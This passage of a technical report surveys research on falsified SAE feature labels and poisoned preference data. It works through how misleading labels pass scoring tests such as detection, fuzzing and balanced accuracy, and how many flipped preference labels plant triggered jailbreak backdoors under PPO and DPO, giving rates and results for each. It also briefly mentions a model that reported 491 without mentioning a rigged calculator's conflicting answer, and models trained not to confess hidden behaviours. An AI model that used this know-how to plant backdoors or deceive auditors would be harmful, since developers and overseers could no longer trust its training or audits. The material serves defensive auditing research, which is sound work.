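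Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They used 2,020 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. They measured every feature's activity on the words of the request in both versions and used a statistical test to find features whose activity shifted consistently. They then ranked those features by the size of the median shift divided by the standard deviation of the shift. A feature with a median shift of 3 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 0.5, so it ranks below one with a median shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 2.

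The defence then pushes the highest-ranked features back towards the values they have without the jailbreak. Across four models and thirteen attacks, it balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as comparable methods that steer without an SAE. It often needed tens or hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues suggest that some earlier attempts failed because researchers chose only a handful of features and may have trusted automatic labels too much. Falsifying every label in the collection would not have affected this defence.

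This approach works because the researchers already had examples of the behaviour they wanted to stop. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have the trigger, so the feature involved may never become active during the audit. Searching the labels is attractive in this situation because it can find a suspicious feature that none of the auditor's prompts would activate, so this is also where a false label does the most harm.

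Choosing features by activity also means trusting the prompts. If volunteers contributed the jailbreaks, a dishonest volunteer could influence which features pass the test. Labels can also affect a later stage, as in *AuditBench*, where the tool ranked features by activity but then used their labels to decide which ones the investigating agent would see. An auditor who wants protection from false labels has to read the activating text before discarding any feature.

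Reading that text doesn't help if the attacker controls the model. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained image networks so that different pictures activated their units most strongly. In one network, the top pictures for a unit included mosques, a teapot and a cocktail shaker before retraining, and binoculars, a tripod and a beer bottle afterwards. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2 per cent. An honest labeller looking at these genuine examples would write a label that fits the pictures but misses much of what the unit does.

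Nanfack and colleagues also designed a fairwashing version, meant to make the pictures that activate chosen units look fairer to a regulator while the model's decisions stay unfair. This version changes the units' activity, so the claim that the feature is unchanged no longer applies. That claim holds only when the auditor has the original model and a trustworthy SAE. A volunteer who only edits labels on a public website cannot alter either of them.

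An auditor who doubts the labels can compare them with evidence from other methods. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview used both emotion vectors (directions in the model's activity associated with emotions) and SAE features, but didn't report the two together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Publishing both for the same episode would let a reader see where the results conflict.

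Behavioural tests do not use feature labels. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. With it, the investigating agent found the hidden behaviour in 58.0 per cent of runs. The tool's advantage was much smaller for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when Sheshadri and colleagues also trained those models not to confess, using the stronger of two methods.

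## Does testing a label against the model expose a false one?

People can't check millions of labels by reading, so researchers have a language model use each label to predict when its feature is active, and they score the predictions. This easily catches a label that has nothing to do with its feature. It is much worse at catching a label that is true but too general, which is the kind a careful attacker would write.

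### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described three scores that researchers still use.

Simulation is the oldest way to test a label against the model. A scoring model takes the label and a passage, then predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

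In detection, a scoring model uses the label to predict only whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. EleutherAI sorted each feature's activating excerpts into ten bands, from weakest to strongest, drew five from each, and added 20 random excerpts on which the feature was inactive. The scoring model received the label with five excerpts at a time and picked out the ones it predicted were activating. Simulation needed about 30 times as much input text.

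Fuzzing tests whether the label fits particular words. The scoring model reads excerpts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In some excerpts the marked words activated the feature, and in others they did not. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score uses 100 activating excerpts and 100 inactive ones with random words marked.

Neuronpedia turns the answers into a score using balanced accuracy:

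balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of activating excerpts that the scoring model matched to the label, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of inactive excerpts it correctly did not match, and FP is the number it wrongly matched. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and so does answering "active" every time.

### How an innocuous label passes

In an invented example, a feature activates when a model falsely tells a customer that a problem is solved. The true label is "false reassurance to a customer". An attacker replaces it with "customer-service conversation". A tester then scores both labels on 50 activating excerpts and 50 random inactive ones.

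The scoring model matches the true label to 46 of the activating excerpts and 1 of the inactive ones, so the label scores (46/50 + 49/50) / 2, or 0.95. It matches the innocuous label to 48 activating excerpts and 3 inactive ones, so that label scores (48/50 + 47/50) / 2, also 0.95. The test would have exposed a label such as "commas in lists", which might match five excerpts of each kind and score 0.50.

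The tester then replaces the random excerpts with honest customer-service chats, which also leave the feature inactive. The true label matches 4 of these and scores 0.92. The innocuous label matches 45, and its score falls to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The honest chats are hard negatives, and a random sample rarely contains enough of them. If they made up 1 per cent of the text, a sample of 50 would contain none about 60 per cent of the time. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, and that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

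Using a different formula on the same excerpts would not have helped the tester. With the random excerpts, the correlation between matching the label and activating the feature is 0.90 for both labels. With the honest chats, it is 0.84 for the true label and 0.12 for the innocuous one.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used a similarity search to find inactive sentences close to those that activate a feature. These inactive sentences were better at proving labels wrong, and they exposed biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. Such a search can only find existing sentences. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, also had a language model help produce counterexamples. They tested features that supposedly respond to reasoning,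 and inserted individual tokens to see whether superficial cues were enough to activate those features.

An attacker who controls the probing dataset could leave out the honest chats, so a tester should collect separate text and run it through the model to confirm that the feature stays inactive.

False labels are harder to expose for features connected with deception. "Your refund went through this morning" is reassuring whether or not it is true, and a 32-token excerpt may not show which. If the hard negatives were honest reassurances, a scoring model given the true label would often have to guess, and that label might score no better than an attacker's "reassuring a customer". The tester would need excerpts long enough to show that the refund had failed.

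### Formulas that reward vague labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 formulas for scoring labels. Its first example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, so "animal" gets a perfect 1 even though it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit, so "dog" gets a perfect 1 even though the unit also responds to the cat.

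They then tested every formula in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they started with the correct label and deleted a random half of its matches, as though the label were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random matches until there were twice as many, as though it were too broad. A reliable formula should give a lower score in both cases. A formula passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units in both tests.

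| Formula | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of units | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

These are averages over eight sets of units from image and language models. The recall result matters because many human studies measure something close to recall by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits. A label as broad as "text" would always fit.

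Correlation passed only when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly. The original simulation score failed both tests. It used a sample in which half the inputs were highly activating, and oversampling those inputs makes correlation behave more like recall.

Balanced accuracy barely penalises an overly broad label because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one excerpt in 1,000 and has a perfect label. If the label is made twice as broad, it wrongly matches about 0.1 per cent of the inactive excerpts. The feature is then inactive on half the excerpts that fit the label, but balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71.

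Random extra matches only crudely imitate a misleading label, so the researchers repeated the test with real categories. For 1,000 units in an image classifier, they replaced the correct label with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of how words are related. An attacker would do something similar. Correlation fell for 99.6 per cent of units and balanced accuracy fell for 64.5 per cent, but recall did not fall for any.

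Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing both tests doesn't prove that a formula is good. Estimating correlation accurately for a rare feature also requires judgements on a large amount of text. Hard negatives can test a label for the same weakness with fewer judgements, but a score from deliberately difficult excerpts doesn't show how the label would perform on ordinary text.

### Labels that fit several features

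Even an accurate label may not identify its feature. In the expert labels that McCann re-examined, a reader who knows a feature's label still has, on average, the equivalent of about seven features to choose from. Detection can't reveal this, because it compares the label with only one feature's activity. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test excerpts, they get the same score.

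McCann proposes a discrimination score that makes the comparison directly:

1. Find the features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature being tested.
2. For each neighbour, collect texts that activate the tested feature but not the neighbour, and texts that do the reverse.
3. Give the scoring model the label and one text of each kind, and ask how likely each text is to activate the tested feature.
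4. Count how often it gives the higher probability to the right text.

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. In the customer-service example, "customer-service conversation" would score poorly against a neighbour that was active on honest chats. If the SAE had no such neighbour, the test might miss the problem. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as one detection score.

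McCann also suggests a less compute-intensive correction that divides a label's detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label. An attacker could get round this by changing a word, because "customer-service conversations" and "customer-service conversation" would count as different labels. The attacker could also use the correction to lower a true label's score. Copying "false reassurance to a customer" onto nine unrelated features would cut the true label's adjusted score from 0.95 to 0.095. The discrimination score would resist both attacks, because it depends on what the features respond to rather than on how often a phrase appears. McCann has not yet tried either score on machine-written labels.

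### Labels that leave something out

If a feature responds to more than one thing, an attacker can also write a label that describes only the harmless part. Suppose 35 of a feature's 50 activating excerpts contain ordinary thanks to a customer and the other 15 contain false reassurance. The attacker labels the feature "thanking a customer". This label matches the 35 and one of 50 random inactive excerpts, so it scores (35/50 + 49/50) / 2, or 0.84, which is respectable for an honest label.

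Hard negatives might not lower this score, because the label is accurate about the part it covers. The evidence is in the 15 excerpts that didn't match. A person could read them in a few minutes, but a tester who looks only at the score never sees them.

A label can also describe what activates a feature and leave out what the feature does. EleutherAI found a feature that was active mainly on function words and punctuation but made the model more likely to produce words such as "she" and "her". The label "function words and punctuation" would accurately describe the text that activates the feature but omit this effect. Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring, which tests a label against the effect of changing the feature's activity, and found that it could explain features that other methods missed. An auditor worried about dangerous behaviour would want to test a label against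 both what activates the feature and what the feature does.

A feature can also have the opposite problem and stay inactive on text it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten more like them. They did not show it the label, so a bad label could not affect the result. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

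Flaws in the new texts did not explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave 83 per cent of the real examples the same rating.

One way to test a label is to have a language model write new text from it and check whether the feature becomes active. If it doesn't, the label may be false, or the feature may be unreliable. Running Tian and colleagues' test first, with texts written from the feature's own examples, helps to separate the two. If the feature responds to those texts but not to texts written from its label, a false label is the more likely explanation.

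### Scores that change from one run to the next

Testers also need to know whether a second test would give the same result. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, aimed to score about 250 features in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features rather than from the procedure. They counted 0.75 or more as good and below 0.5 as poor.

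Detection was the most stable method. Its reliability was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other when only the label's wording changed, but fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when the researchers drew different activating examples from the same text. Fuzzing's reliability never exceeded 0.35, and even rewording the label reduced it to about 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. Their formula differs from Neuronpedia's, so the figures may not apply exactly to Neuronpedia's scores, but EleutherAI had already found that its scoring model couldn't recognise wrongly marked excerpts.

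Average scores don't show how individual features' rankings change from one collection of text to another. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, even though individual features moved up and down the ranking.

A test with low reliability may still catch a wholly unrelated label. Reliability compares features with one another, so it can be low simply because most of them have similar scores. A drop in score from 0.95 to 0.50 would probably still be obvious, but a difference of a few hundredths between two competing labels could easily be noise.

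An attacker could exploit that noise by retesting a label until it passes. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a site accepts any label scoring at least 0.90, a misleading label that averages 0.85 would pass about 16 per cent of the time. In ten attempts, it would have an 82 per cent chance of passing at least once. A site could prevent this by running the test itself, on excerpts drawn after the contributor submits the label, and averaging several runs.

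### Asking people to judge more than the strongest examples

Human raters could replace the scoring model, but they are expensive and make mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026) describes a cheaper way to use paid raters. The raters look at images from across a unit's whole range of activity and mark those that contain the concept in the label.

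Most images contain neither the concept nor anything that activates the unit strongly, so paying people to rate randomly chosen images wastes money. The researchers instead use an image model's guesses about where the concept appears to show raters more of the images likely to affect the correlation. They give those images less weight in the calculation to correct for having chosen them more often. This reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. A better method of combining ratings reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three, so together the two methods reduce the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40.

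An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), gives more detail and larger estimates of the savings. Raters made mistakes about 13 per cent of the time. At that rate, if a rare concept appears in 1 per cent of images and two raters report seeing it, Bayes' rule gives only a 31 per cent chance that it is there. A third such report raises this to 75 per cent. The method therefore combines the ratings with the image model's estimate.

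The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Sybil accounts giving the same false answer would violate that assumption, so a site that recruited anonymous volunteers as raters could receive poisoned ratings as well as poisoned labels.

Even honest labels scored poorly in the 2025 study. For the five labelling methods it tested, the average correlation between a label and the unit's activity was between 0.12 and 0.19. The researchers attribute this partly to methods that focus on the strongest examples and write labels that are too specific. With scores this low, a false label might not stand out from honest ones. The study covered image networks only, and SAE features may be easier to describe.

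### Turning activity into words and back

Natural language autoencoders, the paired models that Neuronpedia began hosting in May 2026, test a description without labelled excerpts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the first model of each pair to describe in words the target model's activity at one token, and the second to rebuild the activity from that description alone.

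If h is the original activity and ĥ is the rebuilt version, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as a fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activity. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing that average every time, and 1 means they are perfect. Their models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

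The method can reveal things the target model doesn't write. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception and awareness of an error, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An auditor could compare such descriptions with a feature's public label and investigate any conflict.

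These descriptions are also useful without any feature labels. The researchers asked an auditing agent to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. With the descriptions, the agent could succeed even without the model's training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help.

But a good reconstruction doesn't show that every statement in the description is true. The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had read, and further training didn't make them less common. One description named a specific Korean chronicle that the text, which was about Korean historical records, never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

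The researchers tried to catch false claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results for individual passages were too noisy to make this more than a weak check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap between reconstruction and correctness in SAEs. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

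The two models could also develop a private code, where the text helps the second model but doesn't mean what it appears to mean. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To test the later models, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. These changes did little damage, so the researchers found little evidence of a code.

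The most serious limit for an auditor looking for a backdoor is that the model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a backdoored model may be unable to describe its trigger, even though other techniques can detect it. The choice of layer also matters. In the misaligned model, a pair trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual odd behaviours but not of the idea that connected them.

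The method is also a poor fit for checking labels in bulk and is better suited to investigating a few suspicious features. Each description covers everything the model represents at one token, so a mention of deception doesn't show which feature is responsible. A description takes about 500 tokens to write, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a passage longer than about 10,000 tokens.

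### Which false labels each test catches

| False label | Invented example | Tests likely to catch it | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the feature | "commas in lists" | Simulation or detection, even with random excerpts | Reading the label alone |
| True but too broad | "customer-service conversation" | Hard negatives; correlation over all text | Detection with random excerpts; ratings of the strongest examples |
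| Equally true of a similar feature | "plural nouns" | Discrimination scoring | Simulation and detection |
| True of only part of the activity | "thanking a customer" | Reading the activating excerpts that don't match | Hard negatives; a lenient pass mark |
| Silent about the feature's effect | "function words and punctuation" | Intervention scoring | Any test of activating text alone |
| Misleading because of facts outside the excerpt | "reassuring a customer" | Longer excerpts; possibly natural language autoencoders | Any score based on short excerpts |

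A label that fails any of these tests needs replacing, whether or not someone falsified it.

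## How many false preference labels does it take to change a model?

In experiments, a few hundred false preference labels, or 0.5 per cent of a dataset, were enough to make a reward model favour harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Changing the language model trained from those labels usually required poisoning 4 or 5 per cent of the dataset. Attackers needed fewer false labels when they could use inside knowledge of the model to choose which records to poison, or could also poison an earlier stage of training. None of these figures is a general threshold, because the effect of a false label depends on how much honest data contradicts it.

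### Sixty labels out of 10,000

The standard formula for reward models is the Bradley–Terry formula. If d is the reward of a safe answer minus the reward of an unsafe one, then:

chance of preferring the safe answer = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

If a share p of raters chose the safe answer, solving the formula for d gives the best-fitting difference, d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 comparisons, 100 of which concern one dangerous subject. On that subject, honest raters choose the safe answer 90 times out of 100, so d = ln(90/10), or +2.20. An attacker flips 60 of the 100 labels at random. On average, 54 of those labels had favoured the safe answer and 6 the unsafe one. The safe answer now has 90 − 54 + 6 = 42 votes against 58, so d = ln(42/58), or −0.32. The reward model therefore scores the unsafe answer higher, although the attacker changed only 0.6 per cent of all labels.

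If the attacker had spread the same 60 flips evenly over all 10,000 comparisons, the safe answer's share on this subject would have fallen from 90 per cent to about 89.5 per cent, and d would have fallen from 2.20 to 2.14.

The next stage of training can magnify a difference as small as −0.32. In the ideal solution, which Kusaka and colleagues write out, the language model's odds of giving the safe answer are its original odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Their experiments used a β of 0.1, at which a difference of −0.32 multiplies the odds by about 0.04. A model that began with even odds would then give the unsafe answer about 96 per cent of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but a narrow majority of false labels can still have a large effect.

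The example makes the attack look easier than it would be, because it treats the dangerous subject as having its own score. A real reward model learns general patterns from all 10,000 comparisons, so the 9,900 honest ones would pull the score back towards the safe answer. This effect is weaker if the attacker can add a trigger to the prompt, because no honest record contains the trigger.

### The first tests on reward models

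In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator of this kind. They took Anthropic's published harmlessness data, added a secret word to some of the prompts, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and measured how often each one scored the safer answer higher.

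| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The 0.5 per cent row represents 212 poisoned pairs. Accuracy below 50 per cent means the reward model rated the more harmful answer higher in most pairs. A model that reversed all of the clean 7B model's judgements would score about 27 per cent, so the reversal was almost complete by 5 per cent poisoning. Accuracy without the trigger barely changed, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary data would have seen nothing wrong.

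The content of the poisoned records made little difference. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about murder, worked about as well as poisoning conversations at random. Every other trigger that Rando and Tramèr tried also worked, including one that was a single token long.

They then used each 7B reward model to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The backdoor survived this stage only when they had poisoned about 5 per cent of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs. At 4 per cent, the reward model was right only 30 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, but the language model trained on its scores still mostly behaved safely.

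### Why the second stage resists

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, which the attacker does not control, and the reward model scores them. A high score for harmful text changes nothing unless the language model sometimes writes harmful text. Rando and Tramèr started from models they had already trained on mostly harmless answers. The penalty for moving away from the original model makes harmful answers even rarer.

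The trigger also has to appear often enough, and 0.5 per cent of prompts is only one in 200. Rando and Tramèr suggest that a larger share of poisoned prompts helps the language model learn that harmful answers earn a reward. They also suspect that the whole training process tolerates false labels because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among honest raters.

Their result depends on how the developer runs the second stage. They assumed the developer would use the same prompts in both stages, as Anthropic had described doing, and would not check for hostile labels. With fresh prompts, the trigger might never appear in the language model's training. Training for two passes instead of one let the attack succeed at a poisoning rate of 3 per cent, as did limiting it to a single subject. The single-subject backdoor had a limited effect on other harmful subjects, but the general one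 also worked on subjects absent from the training data. Supervised training on the same poisoned data, in which the model imitates example answers, did not produce such a general backdoor.

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) later poisoned preference data for text-to-image models and found that reinforcement learning can make the poisoning worse. They report that once the reward model gives slightly higher scores to the attacker's concept, each round of training strengthens this bias by producing more of what the reward model scores highly. Their attacks succeeded up to 96.88 per cent of the time.

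The two results may be compatible. An image generator can probably already draw the attacker's concept, so the reward has something to reinforce, whereas a language model trained to refuse may almost never write the harmful answer. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have compared the two cases directly. But it suggests that the second stage protects less against a bias towards something the model already does, such as praising a brand, than against harmful instructions.

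### Removing the second stage

DPO has no separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but defines the reward for an answer y to a prompt x in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

reward(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. Training on a comparison widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If a false label marks the harmful answer as preferred, training moves probability towards the harmful text, and the model can learn from that text without first writing it by chance.

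This ought to make DPO easier to poison. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that it was, but only for an attacker with inside knowledge. The researchers used the same harmlessness data, which has 42,537 pairs, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. When they chose pairs at random and added a trigger, they had to poison about 4 or 5 per cent of the data to change a Llama 2 model, much as with PPO.

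They then used a copy of the model trained on clean data to choose which pairs to poison. After five passes, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data this way gave a harmfulness rating of 3.42. Random poisoning gave 2.26 at the same share and needed 4 per cent to reach 3.43. About 212 chosen pairs therefore did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. At 0.1 per cent, choosing the pairs made no difference.

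An outsider would struggle to get this advantage, because the most damaging pairs differ from model to model. The top 0.5 per cent for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22 per cent, and those for Llama 2 overlapped with almost none of either. Someone who poisons a public collection usually can't know which model a developer will train on it. Choosing pairs by their difference in reward had not helped Rando and Tramèr much against PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two separate stages make this kind of targeting less effective.

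The attack was far harder without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25 per cent of the labels to make a model generally harmful, even when they chose which pairs to flip, and about 50 per cent when they flipped pairs at random. This fits the worked example, in which honest data on the same subject counteracts the false labels. It also means a contributor who can only vote is much less dangerous than one who can write prompts, at least if the aim is to make a model harmful on every subject.

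DPO does not always turn a learned preference into behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned to make a model hostile to AI when a prompt raised the subject. The attack increased hostile answers to new prompts, but the models' answers only partly reflected the preference they had learned from the poisoned pairs.

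### How the effect grows with the share

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models from several developers, mainly with DPO. In one attack, they added a trigger to the prompts and used a language model to rewrite preferred answers to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump. This takes more than flipping a label, because the attacker has to supply the text of the answer.

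They varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 per cent and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Llama 3 8B and "Tesla", the fitted line was:

ln(frequency) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

This predicts that Tesla appears in about 0.06 per cent of answers with no poisoning, 0.25 per cent at 1 per cent poisoning, and 4.5 per cent at 3 per cent poisoning. Each extra percentage point of poisoning multiplies the frequency by about four.

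Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their own formula predicts little effect at very small amounts. At 0.1 per cent poisoning, the predicted frequency rises only from about 0.06 to 0.07 per cent, which is too small a change to notice or to be worth an advertiser's money. The predicted frequency rises steeply only at higher levels of poisoning, and the formula can't hold beyond about 5.2 per cent, where the prediction passes 100 per cent.

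The same share of poisoned data affected some models far more than others. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the frequency of the chosen names rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5 9B and by about 82 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train therefore can't know how many records to falsify, and a developer can't assume that a percentage that had little effect on one model is safe for another.

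A second attack swapped preferred and rejected answers to make the models worse in one respect when the trigger was present. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B lost 57.7 points on a helpfulness score but only 8.1 on an honesty score. In both attacks, the models' behaviour without the trigger generally changed by less than 2 per cent.

A backdoor could also respond to triggers that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues added the years 2024 and 2025 to poisoned prompts, and 2022 and 2023 to clean ones. Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2023 and about 28 on prompts dated 2026, a year that was not in the training prompts. The model had apparently learned to treat later years as the trigger. A developer could not have worked out from the number of poisoned records how many future prompts would set off the backdoor.

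### What one flip does

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied a simplified form of DPO in which the model's preferences depend on a fixed set of numerical features of each answer. They proved that flipping one preference label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount (the gradient is the direction and strength with which the data pushes the model's parameters).

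Suppose the model currently gives a recorded preference a probability of 90 per cent. The honest label then pushes with only 10 per cent of its full strength, since there is little left to learn from it. The flipped label pushes the other way with 90 per cent, because it contradicts what the model has learned. The total change is 100 per cent of the full strength. If the model had given the preference a probability of 60 per cent, the two parts would have been 40 and 60 per cent, with the same total. In symbols:

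change in gradient = o × β × Δψ

Here o is +1 or −1, depending on which answer the original label preferred, and Δψ is the difference between the features of the two answers. The formula does not depend on the state of the model, so the effects of several flips add up.

This gives a minimum number of flips for any target. Let g be the gradient that the clean data would exert on a model that already behaves as the attacker wants. This gradient pulls the model back towards honest behaviour, so the false labels have to cancel it. Since the features are scaled so that one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where ‖g‖ is the size of g. If ‖g‖ is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips to reach the target exactly.

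The real number may be much higher, because flips can push in directions that don't help the attacker. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack within a given budget can work. These conditions are easier to meet when each comparison has a weak effect and the comparisons push in different directions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of flips.

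The experiments behind this theory were small. In one, the researchers planted seven flips among 50 real comparisons, and their methods found all seven. The theorem is exact only for the simplified model. In a full language model, the effect of a flip generally depends on what the model has already learned, so the effects of separate flips don't simply add up during training.

In November 2025, Kusaka and colleagues asked whether an existing attack could achieve the same result with fewer flipped labels. If a reward model uses n fixed features, the labels affect its final scores only through n totals, one for each feature. When there are far more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels produce the same totals, and some require fewer flips than others. On artificial data, they could begin to reduce the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as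 features.

They tested the idea on real data, starting from an attack that flipped 5 per cent of labels to make models write longer answers. On a safety dataset of 73,907 pairs, they could remove about 8 to 13 per cent of the flips. On Anthropic's full set of 160,800 pairs, they removed 20 to 30 per cent, at best reducing about 8,000 flips to 5,600. On a set of 3,820 pairs, they could not remove any.

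Flipping fewer labels in Anthropic's data also weakened the attack. Phi-3.5-mini's answers were 55 per cent longer than normal before the reduction, but only 27 per cent longer after it. Llama 2 13B kept more of the effect, falling from 163 per cent longer to 127 per cent. The method is therefore a modest improvement for an attacker who can already flip thousands of labels, but it doesn't make an attack with only a handful succeed.

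### Poisoning two stages at once

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before training it on preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages for Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present.

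Poisoning only the first stage, by replacing 2 per cent of the refusals in the example answers with harmful replies, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced that rate to almost zero. A developer who tested the finished model would reasonably have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

False preference labels brought it back. With the smallest Qwen model and DPO, poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8 per cent, and poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the pairs gave 100 per cent. Sanderson and colleagues describe both as a total budget of 1.5 per cent, but the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. Half a per cent of their 4,500 refusals is about 22 examples. If their preference data had the 42,537 pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues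 counted in the same collection, the split attack used about 450 false records and the single-stage attack about 640.

With PPO, the combination mattered even more. Poisoning only the example answers or only 5 per cent of the preference data had almost no effect. Poisoning both largely succeeded in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. This supports the explanation that reinforcement learning needs some harmful answers to reward. The poisoned examples had trained the model to write them, and the poisoned reward model then gave them higher scores.

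Sanderson and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the 5 per cent that was enough for Rando and Tramèr. The disagreement may come from the different models, or from the way each team judged success. Rando and Tramèr also used their poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, for simplicity. That could contribute to the difference, but they report that their attack works even when that stage is clean.

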